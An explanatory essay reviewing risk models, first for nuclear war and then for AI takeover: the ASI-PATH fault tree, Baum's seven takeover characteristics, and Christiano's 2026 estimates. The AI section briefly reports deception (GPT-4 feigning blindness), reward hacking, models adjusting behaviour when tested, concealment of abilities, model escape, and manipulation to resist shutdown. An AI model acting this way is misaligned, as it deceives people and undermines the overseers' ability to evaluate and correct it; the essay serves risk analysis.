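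The tree also includes a terrorist nuclear bomb that one country mistakes for an attack by the other, but this mattered much less than ordinary false alarms. In the main version of the model, the median rate of false alarms reaching an attack conference was 0.01 a year from ordinary causes and 0.0006 a year from terrorism.

### Where the numbers came from

The paper's best data are counts of American false alarms from 1977 to 1983. There were between 43 and 255 display conferences a year. There were two threat conferences in each of three years and none in the other four. The North American Aerospace Defense Command, which runs the warning system, stopped releasing such figures in the mid-1980s, so Barrett and colleagues assumed that the rates had stayed much the same.

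They based the chance of a crisis on work by Martin Hellman, an engineer who had estimated the risk of nuclear war in 2008. They put the chance of a crisis between zero and 6% a year, with 2% most likely, which corresponds to one crisis, the Cuban missile crisis, in 50 years. They assumed that a crisis would last between 13 and 30 days. On average, these values imply only about 14 hours of crisis per year, but those hours account for about half of the estimated risk.

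The authors had almost no evidence about whether a leader would launch. They started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the historical record. Under this rule, if something has never happened in n opportunities, the average estimate of its probability is

1 ÷ (n + 2)

For a launch in calm times, they found one relevant case, in 1995, when Russian leaders considered responding to a Norwegian research rocket and decided against it. With only that case, the average chance of launch is one in three. They found no cases for a crisis, so the average is one in two. A one-in-three chance that a president would start a nuclear war over a peacetime false alarm seems very high, and it comes mostly from the starting assumption. They acknowledged that the shortcomings of their method may be most obvious here.

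### Which assumption matters most

A computer drew values for the uncertain quantities 10,000 times. The model had two versions. Leaders might launch in response to a false alarm at any time in the "Danger Calm" version, but only during a crisis in the "Safe Calm" version.

The estimated yearly probability of war averaged 2% under Danger Calm, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%, and 1% under Safe Calm, with a 90% range of 0.001% to 5%. Barrett later used 1 in 10,000 as his most likely value for nuclear war. This conflicts less with the averages than it appears to, because both distributions have a long upper tail and their most likely values are near the low end.

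The authors also tested two safety measures. One was to keep missile submarines far from the other country's coast, which would give its leaders more time. The other was for a country to take its forces off high alert half the time, without letting its rival know when. These were the median estimates of the yearly probability of war:

| | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
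| One country moves its submarines | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries move their submarines | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries lower their alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The time available for a decision affects the result more than any other assumption in the table. If both countries moved their submarines, the median would fall to a third of its original value under Danger Calm and to a tenth under Safe Calm. Ruling out launches in calm times also cuts the median to a third. Decision time was again among the most important factors in a ranking of the uncertain inputs by their influence on the result, along with the number of threat conferences, the chance that an alarm points to a submarine and the chance that leaders would launch.

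Moving the submarines would help only if the other side believed they had moved, and Barrett and colleagues warned that a country might exploit that belief to make a surprise attack from close range. Lowering the alert has a similar weakness, because a country that learned to detect when the other's forces were off alert would know when to strike.

The overall estimate could be too high or too low. The authors thought they had probably overestimated the chance of a crisis, since most of the evidence came from the Cold War, but the tree leaves out many ways the system could fail. They advised readers to pay more attention to the ranges and trends than to any particular value. Barrett returned to the subject in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, written for RAND in 2016.

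### Fourteen routes to war

A false alarm between two countries is only one way for a nuclear war to start. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, tried to include every important way, for all the countries that have nuclear weapons. They divided nuclear wars into those in which a country knowingly strikes first and those in which it wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack:

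yearly rate of nuclear war = (T × P₁) + (F × P₂)

T is the yearly rate of wars and crises that could provoke a deliberate first strike, and P₁ is the chance that one of them does. F is the yearly rate of false beliefs that an attack has begun, and P₂ is the chance that such a belief leads to a launch.

Six of the 14 scenarios involve a deliberate first strike. The conflict can begin as a conventional war involving a nuclear-armed country, as a proxy war or as a crisis without fighting, and in each case it can escalate because leaders choose to escalate it or because they lose control of events. In the other eight scenarios, a country mistakenly believes it is under attack. Four of these start with a real explosion, which can be an unauthorized detonation, a bomb built by terrorists, or an accident at home or abroad. The other four are false alarms caused by a military exercise, a nonmilitary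 event such as a rocket launch, human error or a technical fault.

Even without real numbers, the equation shows the trade-offs in a policy. In *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, Baum (2018) applied it to keeping nuclear weapons on high alert. High alert may deter a deliberate attack, because the victim could retaliate quickly, but it also makes it easier to launch by mistake. In an invented example, a serious provocation occurs once in ten years and a false belief of attack once in two. On high alert, 1% of provocations and 0.1% of false beliefs lead to war, so the annual probability of war is 0.15%. On low alert, the figures are 1.2% and 0.02%, and the annual probability is 0.13%. Low alert is slightly safer in this case, but it would be slightly more dangerous if 1.5% of provocations led to war on low alert instead of 1.2%. To choose between the policies, a government would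 need to know these probabilities far better than anyone does.

Baum and colleagues first compiled a list of 60 historical incidents, made up of the Second World War and 59 others that might have led to nuclear war. The incidents vary greatly in seriousness. In 1961, a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two nuclear bombs, and five of the six safety devices on one of them failed. In another incident, the Islamic State tried to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. Two of the 14 scenarios have no incidents.

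Frequencies calculated directly from this list would be unreliable. The search was more thorough for some categories than others, and the paper expects American incidents to be overrepresented because the United States is relatively open about them. The list also contains mistakes. It dates the Israeli attack on the USS *Liberty* to 1968, though it correctly places the attack during the Six-Day War of 1967. It describes a memo from Henry Kissinger to President Johnson about bombing North Vietnam, but the memo it cites is from October 1969, when Richard Nixon was president. Such errors are easy to fix and matter little in a list of examples, but they would matter more in a statistical dataset.

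The report gives no probability for any scenario or for nuclear war as a whole. The authors thought any number they produced would involve a lot of guesswork and probably be badly wrong.

### The Norwegian rocket in both models

The 1995 incident shows how the two models use history. On January 25, Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the northern coast of Norway. It flew like a submarine-launched missile that could explode high in the atmosphere and blind Russian radar ahead of a larger attack. Russian nuclear forces went on full alert, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the suitcase used to authorize a launch. Russian satellites found no further missiles, and officers declared a false alarm. The rocket was on a scientific mission, and Norway had told Russia about the launch beforehand, but the message never reached the radar operators.

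The 2018 model counts the Norwegian launch in the false-belief half of the equation, as a false alarm caused by a nonmilitary event. It adds one case to F, the rate of false beliefs, and one case to P₂ in which the leaders did not launch. Military planners can avoid provocative exercises when tensions are high, but scientific launches happen at all times, so Baum and colleagues conclude that only better monitoring can reduce the danger from them. That seems too narrow, because in this case a working system for passing on the Norwegian message would have been enough.

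In the 2013 model, the rocket counts as an attack conference in calm times. That one case lowers the average chance of a launch from one in two to one in three, and a second incident that ended without a launch would lower it to one in four. A near miss is thus evidence of danger, because it shows that the alarm can reach the president, but also of safety, because the president didn't launch.

The 2013 paper is slightly inconsistent about this. Barrett and colleagues counted the rocket as an attack conference when they estimated the chance of launch, but not when they estimated how often threat conferences become attack conferences. For that step, they used the formula for an event that has never happened. Under their method, counting one such case instead of none would double the average estimate for that step.

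The 2018 report says it will not judge how close the incidents came to nuclear war and leaves that question to later research. Elsewhere, however, it says that the rocket "nearly saw Russia launch nuclear weapons", which may be true but is a judgment of that kind.

### What a nuclear war would do

The harm of nuclear war is at least as hard to estimate as its probability. *A Model For The Impacts Of Nuclear War* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) divides the effects of a nuclear explosion into five branches. Thermal radiation is the flash of heat, which burns people and starts fires. Blast knocks down buildings. Ionizing radiation causes sickness, and an electromagnetic pulse can damage electrical equipment over a wide area. The last branch, human perceptions, covers how people and governments react. For example, the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have changed attitudes to warfare in ways that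 shaped the Cold War.

These branches lead into 15 modules, such as fire, infectious disease and damage to infrastructure, which are reused wherever the same kind of harm appears. In one chain, nuclear winter causes harvests to fail. Hungry people then get sick more easily and can do less work, and society starts to malfunction. Less sunlight and rain also reduce solar and hydroelectric power, so survivors may burn more fossil fuel, although the loss of farming would reduce greenhouse gas emissions.

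Disease could be among the largest effects of nuclear war. Baum points out that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed many more people than the First World War and might have been much milder without the war. Studies of nuclear war have mentioned this connection but not examined it in much detail.

The impacts model maps what causes what but doesn't estimate how strong each connection is. GCRI had also not finished the part that would describe the war itself, including which countries fight, how many weapons they use and what they hit. Without that part, the model cannot show whether a given war would kill ten million people or a billion, or whether it would cross the threshold for a global catastrophe. The Global Challenges Foundation, which helped to fund the probability report, published Baum's *New Models of Nuclear War Assessment* (2017) and called the models the first ever to consider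 the total probability and impact of nuclear war, although they don't calculate either one.

Baum had a good reason to start with a map, since a complete one at least makes it obvious what an estimate has left out. Researchers have tended to count the harms that are easiest to calculate, such as deaths from blast, and to leave out social and economic collapse. Baum also criticized a 2013 estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could put two billion people at risk of starvation. He thought the basic idea was sound, but the study used single values for very uncertain quantities and seldom acknowledged the uncertainty.

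The harm from nuclear war remains hard to estimate in later work. James Scouras writes in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that an electromagnetic pulse could cause anything from minor electrical disturbances to the complete collapse of the grid, and that nuclear winter might kill more people than blast, prompt radiation and fallout. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study from the main scientific advisory body in the United States, reports that current knowledge is still too limited to estimate the harm to society precisely. The study leaves out radioactive fallout, which GCRI's map includes.

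### The exchange in *Futures*

Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed ten methods for estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe and compiled a list of published estimates with the method behind each one. Baum (2020) reexamined the ten methods in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, published in the journal *Futures*, and found that the ones that give the best results are the hardest to use. An analyst can produce a number quickly but may easily miss its flaws. A careful analysis avoids them, but Baum held that it is not always worth the effort.

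Baum also distinguished the probability that an event occurs from the probability that it would be severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe. The second is complicated to estimate when a catastrophe unfolds slowly or when several happen at once. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of nuclear war would therefore not give the chance of an existential catastrophe.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that there is a tradeoff between rigor and ease of use, but replied that researchers in the field could easily improve on both. They also worried that a term like "existential catastrophe" can carry a value judgment, and argued that the right kind of probability claim depends on the context.

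Both sides have a point, and GCRI's nuclear work illustrates both points. The 2018 model is much more complete than the 2013 one, but so demanding that GCRI never filled in the numbers, as Baum's tradeoff would predict. Yet GCRI could have improved it with fairly little effort, for example by asking a dozen historians to rate independently how close each of the 60 incidents came to war, and publishing the spread of their answers. This would have shown which incidents the experts disagree about, though it would not have settled the probability. Baum had listed such an assessment as a task for future research.

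### Can near misses support a probability?

The only nuclear war so far took place in 1945. In 2018 this gave a historical frequency of one war in 72 years, or 1.4% a year. Baum and colleagues reject that figure as a guide to the present, because in 1945 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation. They use near misses as further evidence.

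Hellman's 2008 estimate shows the limits of historical evidence. He estimated the annual probability that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis leads to all-out nuclear war by multiplying four numbers. Events that could start such a crisis occur at 6% a year, and a third of them become crises. Each crisis then has a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, which in turn has a 10% to 50% chance of leading to all-out war. The result is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. Hellman took the first two numbers from history, although from only three events. The last two are guesses, and they account for all of the 25-fold difference between the low and high estimates.

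More near misses would not necessarily improve the estimate. Suppose there have been two threat conferences a year for 37 years, and none has become an attack conference. By the rule in the 2013 paper, the average chance that a threat conference becomes an attack conference is 1 in 76, which gives 0.026 attack conferences a year. With only one threat conference a year, the chance would be 1 in 39, and the result would still be 0.026. The number of alarms almost cancels out because each false alarm lowers the estimated chance that the next alarm will escalate. Barrett and colleagues saw this effect in their results, where lowering the assumed rate of false alarms did not lower the estimated risk of war in proportion.

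So a simple count of near misses adds little to what we can learn from how long the world has gone without a war, and a few decades without one is weak evidence about how likely war is. If the yearly chance of inadvertent war were 2%, the chance of going 37 years without one would be 47%. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be 96%. The record is only about twice as likely under the lower figure, although the two figures differ by a factor of 20. But the authors calculated that the record was enough to reject, with 95% confidence, any yearly probability above 8%.

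To learn more from near misses, an analyst has to judge how close each one came to nuclear war, often from poor evidence. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. In one account, the captain wanted to fire it and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused, which may have prevented a nuclear war. The submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov had helped to calm the captain, but that the crew never came close to firing the torpedo intentionally. If that is right, the incident is much weaker evidence about the risk. Experts also disagree about near misses as a whole. A 2014 study from Chatham House, a British think tank, found that many incidents had come quite close to nuclear war, while Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none had since 1945.

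Near misses can therefore support a wide range of probabilities rather than a single figure. They are more useful for finding weak points. Leaders should have more than a few minutes to decide, and a warning from Norway should reach the people watching the radar, whether the risk is 0.1% or 1% a year.

### Ukraine and newer estimates

The war in Ukraine exposes another weakness in the 2013 model, which has only two conditions, calm and crisis, and assumes that a crisis lasts at most 30 days. A war that has kept relations between Russia and the West tense for years fits neither. Barrett and colleagues did warn in 2013 that relations might deteriorate. The 2018 list of incidents includes the earlier fighting in Ukraine, from 2013 to 2015, with a note that it could count as a direct war, a crisis or something else, depending on whose point of view one takes.

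Forecasters can respond to events more quickly. In March 2022, shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Robert de Neufville, who had co-written the probability report, estimated a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill at least one person by July 1. No one used a nuclear weapon, but this doesn't show that the forecast was too high, because an event with a 4% chance fails to happen 24 times out of 25. The forecast also isn't comparable with the 2013 estimate, which is a yearly average and covers only war by mistake. Judging the accuracy of such forecasts would require a long series of them on similar questions.

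In a February 2026 article on Ukraine and nuclear war, Baum wrote that the risk of nuclear escalation may seem low, but that there are warning signs this could change. Rising tension could increase all four numbers in the 2018 equation at once, making provocations and false beliefs more frequent and each more likely to lead to a launch. If each number doubled, the yearly rate of nuclear war would be four times as high, so a long-run average could badly understate the risk during a year of high tension.

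## Modeling how AI could take over

GCRI's researchers used fault trees to model how AI could take control of the world, as they had for nuclear war. They could count false alarms and near misses for nuclear war, but had no comparable data for AI. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) maps the ways a superintelligence could seize control from humanity and cause a global catastrophe. A journal published the model, called ASI-PATH (Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model), in 2017. In 2024, Baum assessed existing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and concluded that they were far from able to take over.

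### Six conditions

ASI-PATH covers one kind of scenario, in which people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. The seed AI produces a more intelligent AI, which produces an even more intelligent one, and so on until the result is a superintelligence. This process is called takeoff. The superintelligence then gains a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for enough power to dominate the world completely, and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

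Six conditions must all hold for this to happen:

1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible. Some researchers doubt that humans could ever build an AI as intelligent as themselves, or that such an AI could go on to build better ones.
2. Someone builds a seed AI.
3. Containment fails. Containment is any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive advantage, either by limiting the takeoff or by restricting the superintelligence that comes out of it.
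4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe. A few authors have suggested that any sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative. Steve Omohundro argued that, on the contrary, almost any simple goal could be dangerous. An AI that wanted only to play better chess might hoard the world's resources to do it.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on its goals. Bostrom argued that nobody could deter a superintelligence that already had a decisive advantage.

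Barrett and Baum also assumed that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, so an AI that ruled the world and treated people well would count as a safe outcome. They took this position because much of the literature did, and acknowledged that it is contestable.

### Under the six conditions

The tree breaks several of the conditions down further. A seed AI might have a new design or be a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain. An emulation requires three steps, joined by an AND gate: scanning a brain in enough detail, turning the scan into a digital model and running the simulation. A new design could succeed in more ways. The AI could have roughly human intelligence in all respects, or it could be worse than people at most things but very good at AI research.

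The speed of the takeoff matters for almost everything else, because people can watch and correct an AI that improves slowly but have no chance to step in during a fast takeoff. Some researchers expect that an early seed AI would improve more slowly because it would run on weaker hardware. Building one early might therefore make it easier to contain, but would also leave less time to work out how to give it safe goals. Without numbers, the tree can't show which effect is larger.

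ASI-PATH also includes five things people could do to reduce the risk. Review boards could stop or redirect dangerous projects, although a national board has no power over foreign projects and may never hear of secret ones. Funders could support safety research. People could enhance their own abilities to keep up with the AI, developers could build restrictions into it, and other AI systems could restrain it. Each measure has a separate arrow to every event it might influence, because its effect can vary. A review board might work well against a large, dedicated project but badly against an AI that emerged from existing computer networks.

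Barrett and Baum were least sure about an AI's goals. Some researchers wanted developers to prove mathematically, before launch, that these goals would stay safe as the AI improved. Others preferred to train the AI with reward and punishment as it developed. Such training is possible only in a slow takeoff, and critics warned that goals that seemed safe in training might not stay safe outside it. Companies that make large language models have mostly relied on training. One standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. The researcher Paul Christiano helped invent it, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a long interview about the risk of takeover.

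Because nobody knew which safety measures an AI would need, two gates in the tree are labeled "AND/OR?". One of them joins four kinds of measure developers could build in before launch, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to later correction. If any one of the four would make the AI safe, all of them have to fail before there is a problem, but if the AI needs all four, a single failure is enough. Suppose each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing. The whole effort then has about a 6% chance of failing if one measure is enough, and about a 94% chance if all four are necessary. Better estimates for the individual measures would hardly matter until someone found out which kind of gate it is.

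### Why the missing numbers matter

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, so the tree shows what would have to go wrong but not how likely that is. They considered many of the quantities highly uncertain and thought that estimating them rigorously would take much more research, which they left for later.

Estimating the probability of each condition would not have been enough, because the overall risk also depends on how the conditions are related. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six conditions has a 50% chance of holding. If they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. But the last three conditions all concern how the AI behaves, and they could easily have a common cause. Designers who badly misunderstood how an AI forms its goals would probably fail to make those goals safe, and might also be wrong to expect the AI to correct itself or respond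 to threats. If those three conditions always hold or fail together, they count as one, and the probability rises to 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

That is four times as high, even though none of the six estimates changed. The overall probability would be 50% if all six conditions held or failed together, and zero if some of them could never hold at the same time. So someone who knows only that each condition has a 50% chance knows very little about the overall probability.

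The usual remedy is to estimate the probability of each condition assuming the earlier ones hold. For instance, if Bostrom is right about deterrence, the sixth condition is nearly certain once containment has failed. If the other five are independent and each has a 50% probability, the combined probability is then 3.1% instead of 1.6%. Analysts who treat all the conditions in a long list as independent will tend to underestimate the risk, because they let every condition shrink the product, even one that the earlier conditions make nearly certain.

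The tree is more useful for choosing safeguards. Since all six conditions must hold, halving the chance of any one of them halves the total probability, provided the others stay the same. A funder can therefore look for the cheapest condition to change without knowing the total probability. But this requires estimating how much each measure would achieve, and there was hardly any evidence about most of the measures in ASI-PATH.

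The model also leaves out any takeover without a self-improving AI. Later models of this kind are broader. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, examined six AI risks and treated sudden and gradual loss of control as separate ones.

### Seven characteristics

By 2023, language models were good enough that people had begun to worry about existing systems taking over. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) examined whether the worry was justified. He listed what an AI would probably need to take over and compared the list with what language models could do. He gave little detail about dangerous designs, to avoid helping anyone build one.

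Baum considered two kinds of takeover. In a rapid one, a single AI system gains enormous abilities and overpowers everyone, much as in ASI-PATH. In a gradual one, people hand over more and more of the economy to many connected AI systems because the systems work well. Eventually people can no longer manage without these systems, which can run on their own. Baum took the idea of a gradual takeover partly from a 2019 essay by Christiano.

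These are the seven characteristics:

| Characteristic | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Increases its own abilities, for example by rewriting its code or getting more computing power |
| Strategizing | Plans toward distant goals against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Gets people and institutions to help it, whether or not they realize it |
| Hacking | Exploits security flaws in pursuit of its own goals |
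| Technology research | Develops new technologies it can use against humans |
| Economic productivity | Earns resources, or does so much of the economy's work that it no longer needs people |
| Dangerous goals | Pursues aims that would lead it to take over and cause a catastrophe |

The first six come from Bostrom. Baum warned that the characteristics might be neither necessary nor sufficient, and he put them into a deliberately simple formula:

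R = P_T × P_K

P_T is the probability that the AI could take over, and it depends on the first six characteristics. P_K is the probability that the AI would do so and cause a catastrophe, given that it could. Severity doesn't appear because Baum treats every such event as extreme, so R is simply a probability.

In ASI-PATH, removing any one condition prevents the catastrophe, but any of the six abilities can support another or make up for its absence. An AI that earned money could buy computing power, and a persuasive one could get people to do things it couldn't do itself. P_T is therefore not a product of six numbers, and Baum did not say how to calculate it.

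Under the formula, if P_T is 1%, then R is at most 1%, however dangerous the AI's goals are. Baum's reassuring verdict on the models of 2024 relied almost entirely on this limit. He found that P_T was low, perhaps very low, so he did not have to settle what the models' goals were.

### How the evidence has changed

Most of Baum's evidence came from 2022 and 2023, when the best-known models were ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which came out of an international meeting on AI safety, documents the rapid advances in frontier systems since then. Some of his findings have held up much better than others.

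Baum thought strategizing was arguably the most important ability and found models poor at it. In one test, researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. GPT-4 answered "We need both to survive", which reverses to "Survive to both need we". A word puzzle is weak evidence about whether a model could outwit humanity, but Baum also cited similar failures on other planning tasks. Current models plan far better than GPT-4 did, so these tests no longer support a low estimate of P_T.

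The finding had a weakness even when Baum wrote it, because a language model that can't plan may still be part of a system that can. In 2022, researchers at Meta had combined a language model with separate planning software, and the resulting system played the strategy game Diplomacy at a human level. Baum recognized this weakness and called for research on such combined systems, which he thought might be the main way language models contributed to the risk.

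On intelligence amplification, Baum described a study in which a language model wrote answers to math and science questions and then improved by training on them. In another, models wrote a million programming problems with solutions and used them to get better at programming. These gains were real but limited to narrow areas, and human engineers with huge computing budgets were still responsible for most progress. Baum said he would be much more worried if existing models did most of the research and development behind new ones. Christiano thinks something like this could happen soon. He told Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and he expects AI systems to do much of the work of developing it.

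Social manipulation was one of two areas in which Baum thought AI showed substantial promise. GPT-4 had reportedly claimed a vision impairment to get a human worker's help with a test meant to keep out robots. In a game where one player secretly kills the others, more advanced models were better at getting away with it. Baum noted that a game is much simpler than real life and that models still made things up. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano, in one of his Toronto lectures in November 2026, said a more capable system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI or the government was the problem. This is a forecast, but it requires little more than the fluency models already had in 2024, applied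 with better planning.

Baum thought language models could help people attack or defend computer systems, but he saw no sign that they could carry out such operations by themselves for their own ends. The tools have improved. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, found that frontier models make cyberattacks faster, larger and more complex. They also strengthen defense, but the costs may favor the attacker.

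There are also signs that the distinction has become less clear. A Center for AI Safety newsletter cited in *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) is titled "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic". A model escaping is much closer to what Baum said was missing than a criminal using a chatbot is, though it is still far from a model successfully resisting everyone who wants to shut it down. Baum wrote a commentary on recent AI cybersecurity incidents in July 2026.

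Baum's main example for technology research was Galactica, a scientific model that Meta took offline after three days because it invented false science. More successful research models existed, but developers had built them for specific fields such as chemistry, which made them less useful for anything else a takeover would require. That contrast has weakened now that general-purpose models can do serious research. Developing a new weapon or surveillance system would also take experience with the physical world, but according to Patel, Christiano thinks that even an AI trained entirely inside a data center could have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with it.

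Baum also saw promise in economic productivity, but noted that companies were losing a lot of money on their models and might not earn it back. This doubt looks much weaker now. According to the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, revenues from frontier models grew by more than 400% in a year, and AI investment in 2026 was on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy. Growth may not continue at that rate, and one part of Patel's interview is about why it was slowing. The revenue also goes to companies, not to the models. Revenue is only a rough guide to how much of the economy could still function if people switched the models off, which would matter more for a gradual takeover.

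Baum thought several things might hold language models back. Developers could run out of high-quality text, which would happen by 2026 according to one projection, or investors could decide that bigger models weren't worth the cost. He drew a curve by hand, to show that it was imprecise, in which the risk rises as models get larger and then levels off. If the curve levels off below the point where takeover becomes possible, making models larger will never make takeover possible. Baum didn't claim to know where the curve would level off, and investors have so far not acted as if they expect it to.

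### The question of goals

Baum's website says the 2024 paper found that language models fell short on all seven characteristics, but the paper supports this only for the six abilities. Baum left open whether the models had the seventh, dangerous goals, and if anything leaned toward thinking they did.

Baum started from a language model's basic task of picking the next token, a short piece of text. A model could do this better with more computing power, and better still with all the resources in the world. The task does not require humans to be alive. Baum described a scenario in which a model turns the planet into a factory for choosing tokens, and stressed that it was an illustration and not a prediction.

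The example assumes that a model will have the goal its developers trained it to pursue, which isn't obvious. Evolution shaped people to have children, and many decide not to. But a model with an unintended goal could be just as dangerous.

Baum also considered the more hopeful possibility that a model which has learned only statistical patterns in text might not know there is an outside world it could make use of, and so would have no reason to take over. But he acknowledged that a model that knows so little about the world probably couldn't take over anyway, so the argument fails for models that could.

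In 2024 this hardly affected the result, because P_T was low. As AI abilities improve, the six abilities rule out less, so the estimate depends much more on the characteristic Baum could say least about. If P_T rises from 1% to 50%, a P_K of 10% means a 5% risk, while a P_K of 90% means 45%.

Evidence about goals is also hard to interpret. A model can learn to earn high scores in training without doing what its developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. According to Patel, Christiano expects fixes for reward hacks and better grading to help only for the next few generations of models. He also said in Toronto, according to Gibbs, that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator is looking for. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently elsewhere.

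This is a problem for Baum's whole method, which compares the characteristics an AI would need with those that people have observed. He had listed the possibility that models conceal their abilities as one reason not to put P_T at zero, and noted that concealment is difficult to rule out for any AI system. That was reasonable when the worry was theoretical. If models now respond to being tested, a finding that they lack some dangerous characteristic is weaker evidence than it was in 2024.

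### Bags of heuristics

Baum has remained skeptical that a takeover is close. In an April 2025 commentary, *Parsing AI risk in early 2025*, he observed that experts were sharply divided and based his own doubts on the theory that language models are "bags of heuristics".

A heuristic is a rule of thumb. According to the theory, a model learns an enormous number of these rules in training, each of which works in certain situations, rather than a general understanding of the world. For instance, a model might add 68 and 57 without carrying a digit, by combining a rule that the answer ends in 5 with another that it lies between 120 and 130, which gives 125.

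If the theory is right, models should do well on problems that resemble their training data and become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. Taking over the world would be an extremely unfamiliar problem, especially with people working against the AI. Baum had made a related point in 2024 by citing researchers who believe that deep learning, the technique behind language models, has fundamental limits. Experts already disagreed about this, and a 2021 study had found them split over whether deep learning could handle every type of intelligence.

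The theory describes how models work, though, and doesn't set a limit on what they can do. A large enough bag of heuristics might cover most of the situations that matter, and developers keep adding to it by training models on more kinds of tasks. Human experts rely heavily on rules of thumb too. A gradual takeover also wouldn't need any one system to understand the whole world, because people would hand over the economy one job at a time to systems that did each job well. The argument is a better reason to doubt a sudden takeover by a single model than a gradual one by many.

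Baum returned to the subject in April 2026 with *AI risk and strategy, early 2026*. He described the past year's progress in AI as mixed and set out a strategy that accounted for the difficult politics of the United States. In mid-2026, he wrote on his website that he still considered an imminent takeover unlikely, but acknowledged "some worrying uncertainty".

### Christiano's estimate

Christiano is much more worried. He began the first Toronto lecture by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He led research at OpenAI on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Shortly before the lectures, he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

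A few days later, he told Patel that the risk of takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports a risk of nearly 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. A constant risk of 10% a year would come to only 27% over three years. Reaching 50% would require an average of about 21% a year, so the three-year estimate implies either that the danger grows or that companies do less to prevent it.

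Barrett and Baum's tree helps show what such an estimate depends on. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year covers the tree's first two conditions, that superintelligence is possible and that someone builds it. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. If developers relied on one such approach and nothing else restrained the AI, the chance of takeover within the year would be at least 1/3 × 1/2, or about 17%. Christiano did not present this calculation, and combining approaches might work better than using any one alone, but the result is consistent with his "significantly more" than 10%.

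Someone who put the chance of superintelligence within a year at 1% and kept everything else the same would get 0.5%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast AI will improve. Christiano's argument doesn't require the models of November 2026 to be able to take over, so he could accept most of what Baum wrote about the models of 2024 and still be alarmed.

The two figures also measure slightly different things. Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" as humans do today, and nobody can stop them. He thinks many people would quite possibly die, but his definition doesn't require it. Baum's R includes only takeovers that end in catastrophe, so it should be somewhat lower than Christiano's figure even if the two men agreed about everything else.

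Neither has a track record on questions like this. Baum advised against relying heavily on any one expert's opinion about future models, including his own, and suspected that nobody has real expertise in the probability of takeover. That is a good reason not to treat either 10% or a low estimate as a measurement.

### Waiting for warning signs

In 2024 Baum recommended watching language models for progress on the characteristics that a takeover would require. If the signs got worse, governments and companies could take stronger measures, such as halting research until they had dealt with the danger. Until then, he thought extreme measures might not be justified. One was the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for a worldwide ban on new models, which countries would enforce with air strikes on data centers if necessary. The ban presents another risk-risk tradeoff. China and the United States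 both have nuclear weapons and major AI developers, so enforcing it could increase the risk of nuclear war.

Christiano wants companies to stop working on better algorithms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying "I think they should stop that right now". He argues that if a company built a superintelligence and then delayed using it for safety reasons, someone might steal it or the methods behind it, and the delay would achieve little. He therefore wants companies to secure their models and research first. He also doubts that companies or governments are prepared well enough to notice when things start to go wrong and respond in time.

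Baum's plan works only if there is enough time to act between the warning and the takeover. A gradual takeover might allow years, but a rapid one might allow very little time, and by Baum's account any measures would have to come beforehand because people could do nothing afterward. Anyone who adopts the plan also commits to acting when the warning signs appear. Since 2024, models have become better at hacking and much more important to the economy, and both changes are on his list of warning signs. By his reasoning, the case for stronger measures is better now than when he wrote the paper, even if language models turn out to be bags of heuristics.

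## The 2017 and 2020 surveys of AGI projects

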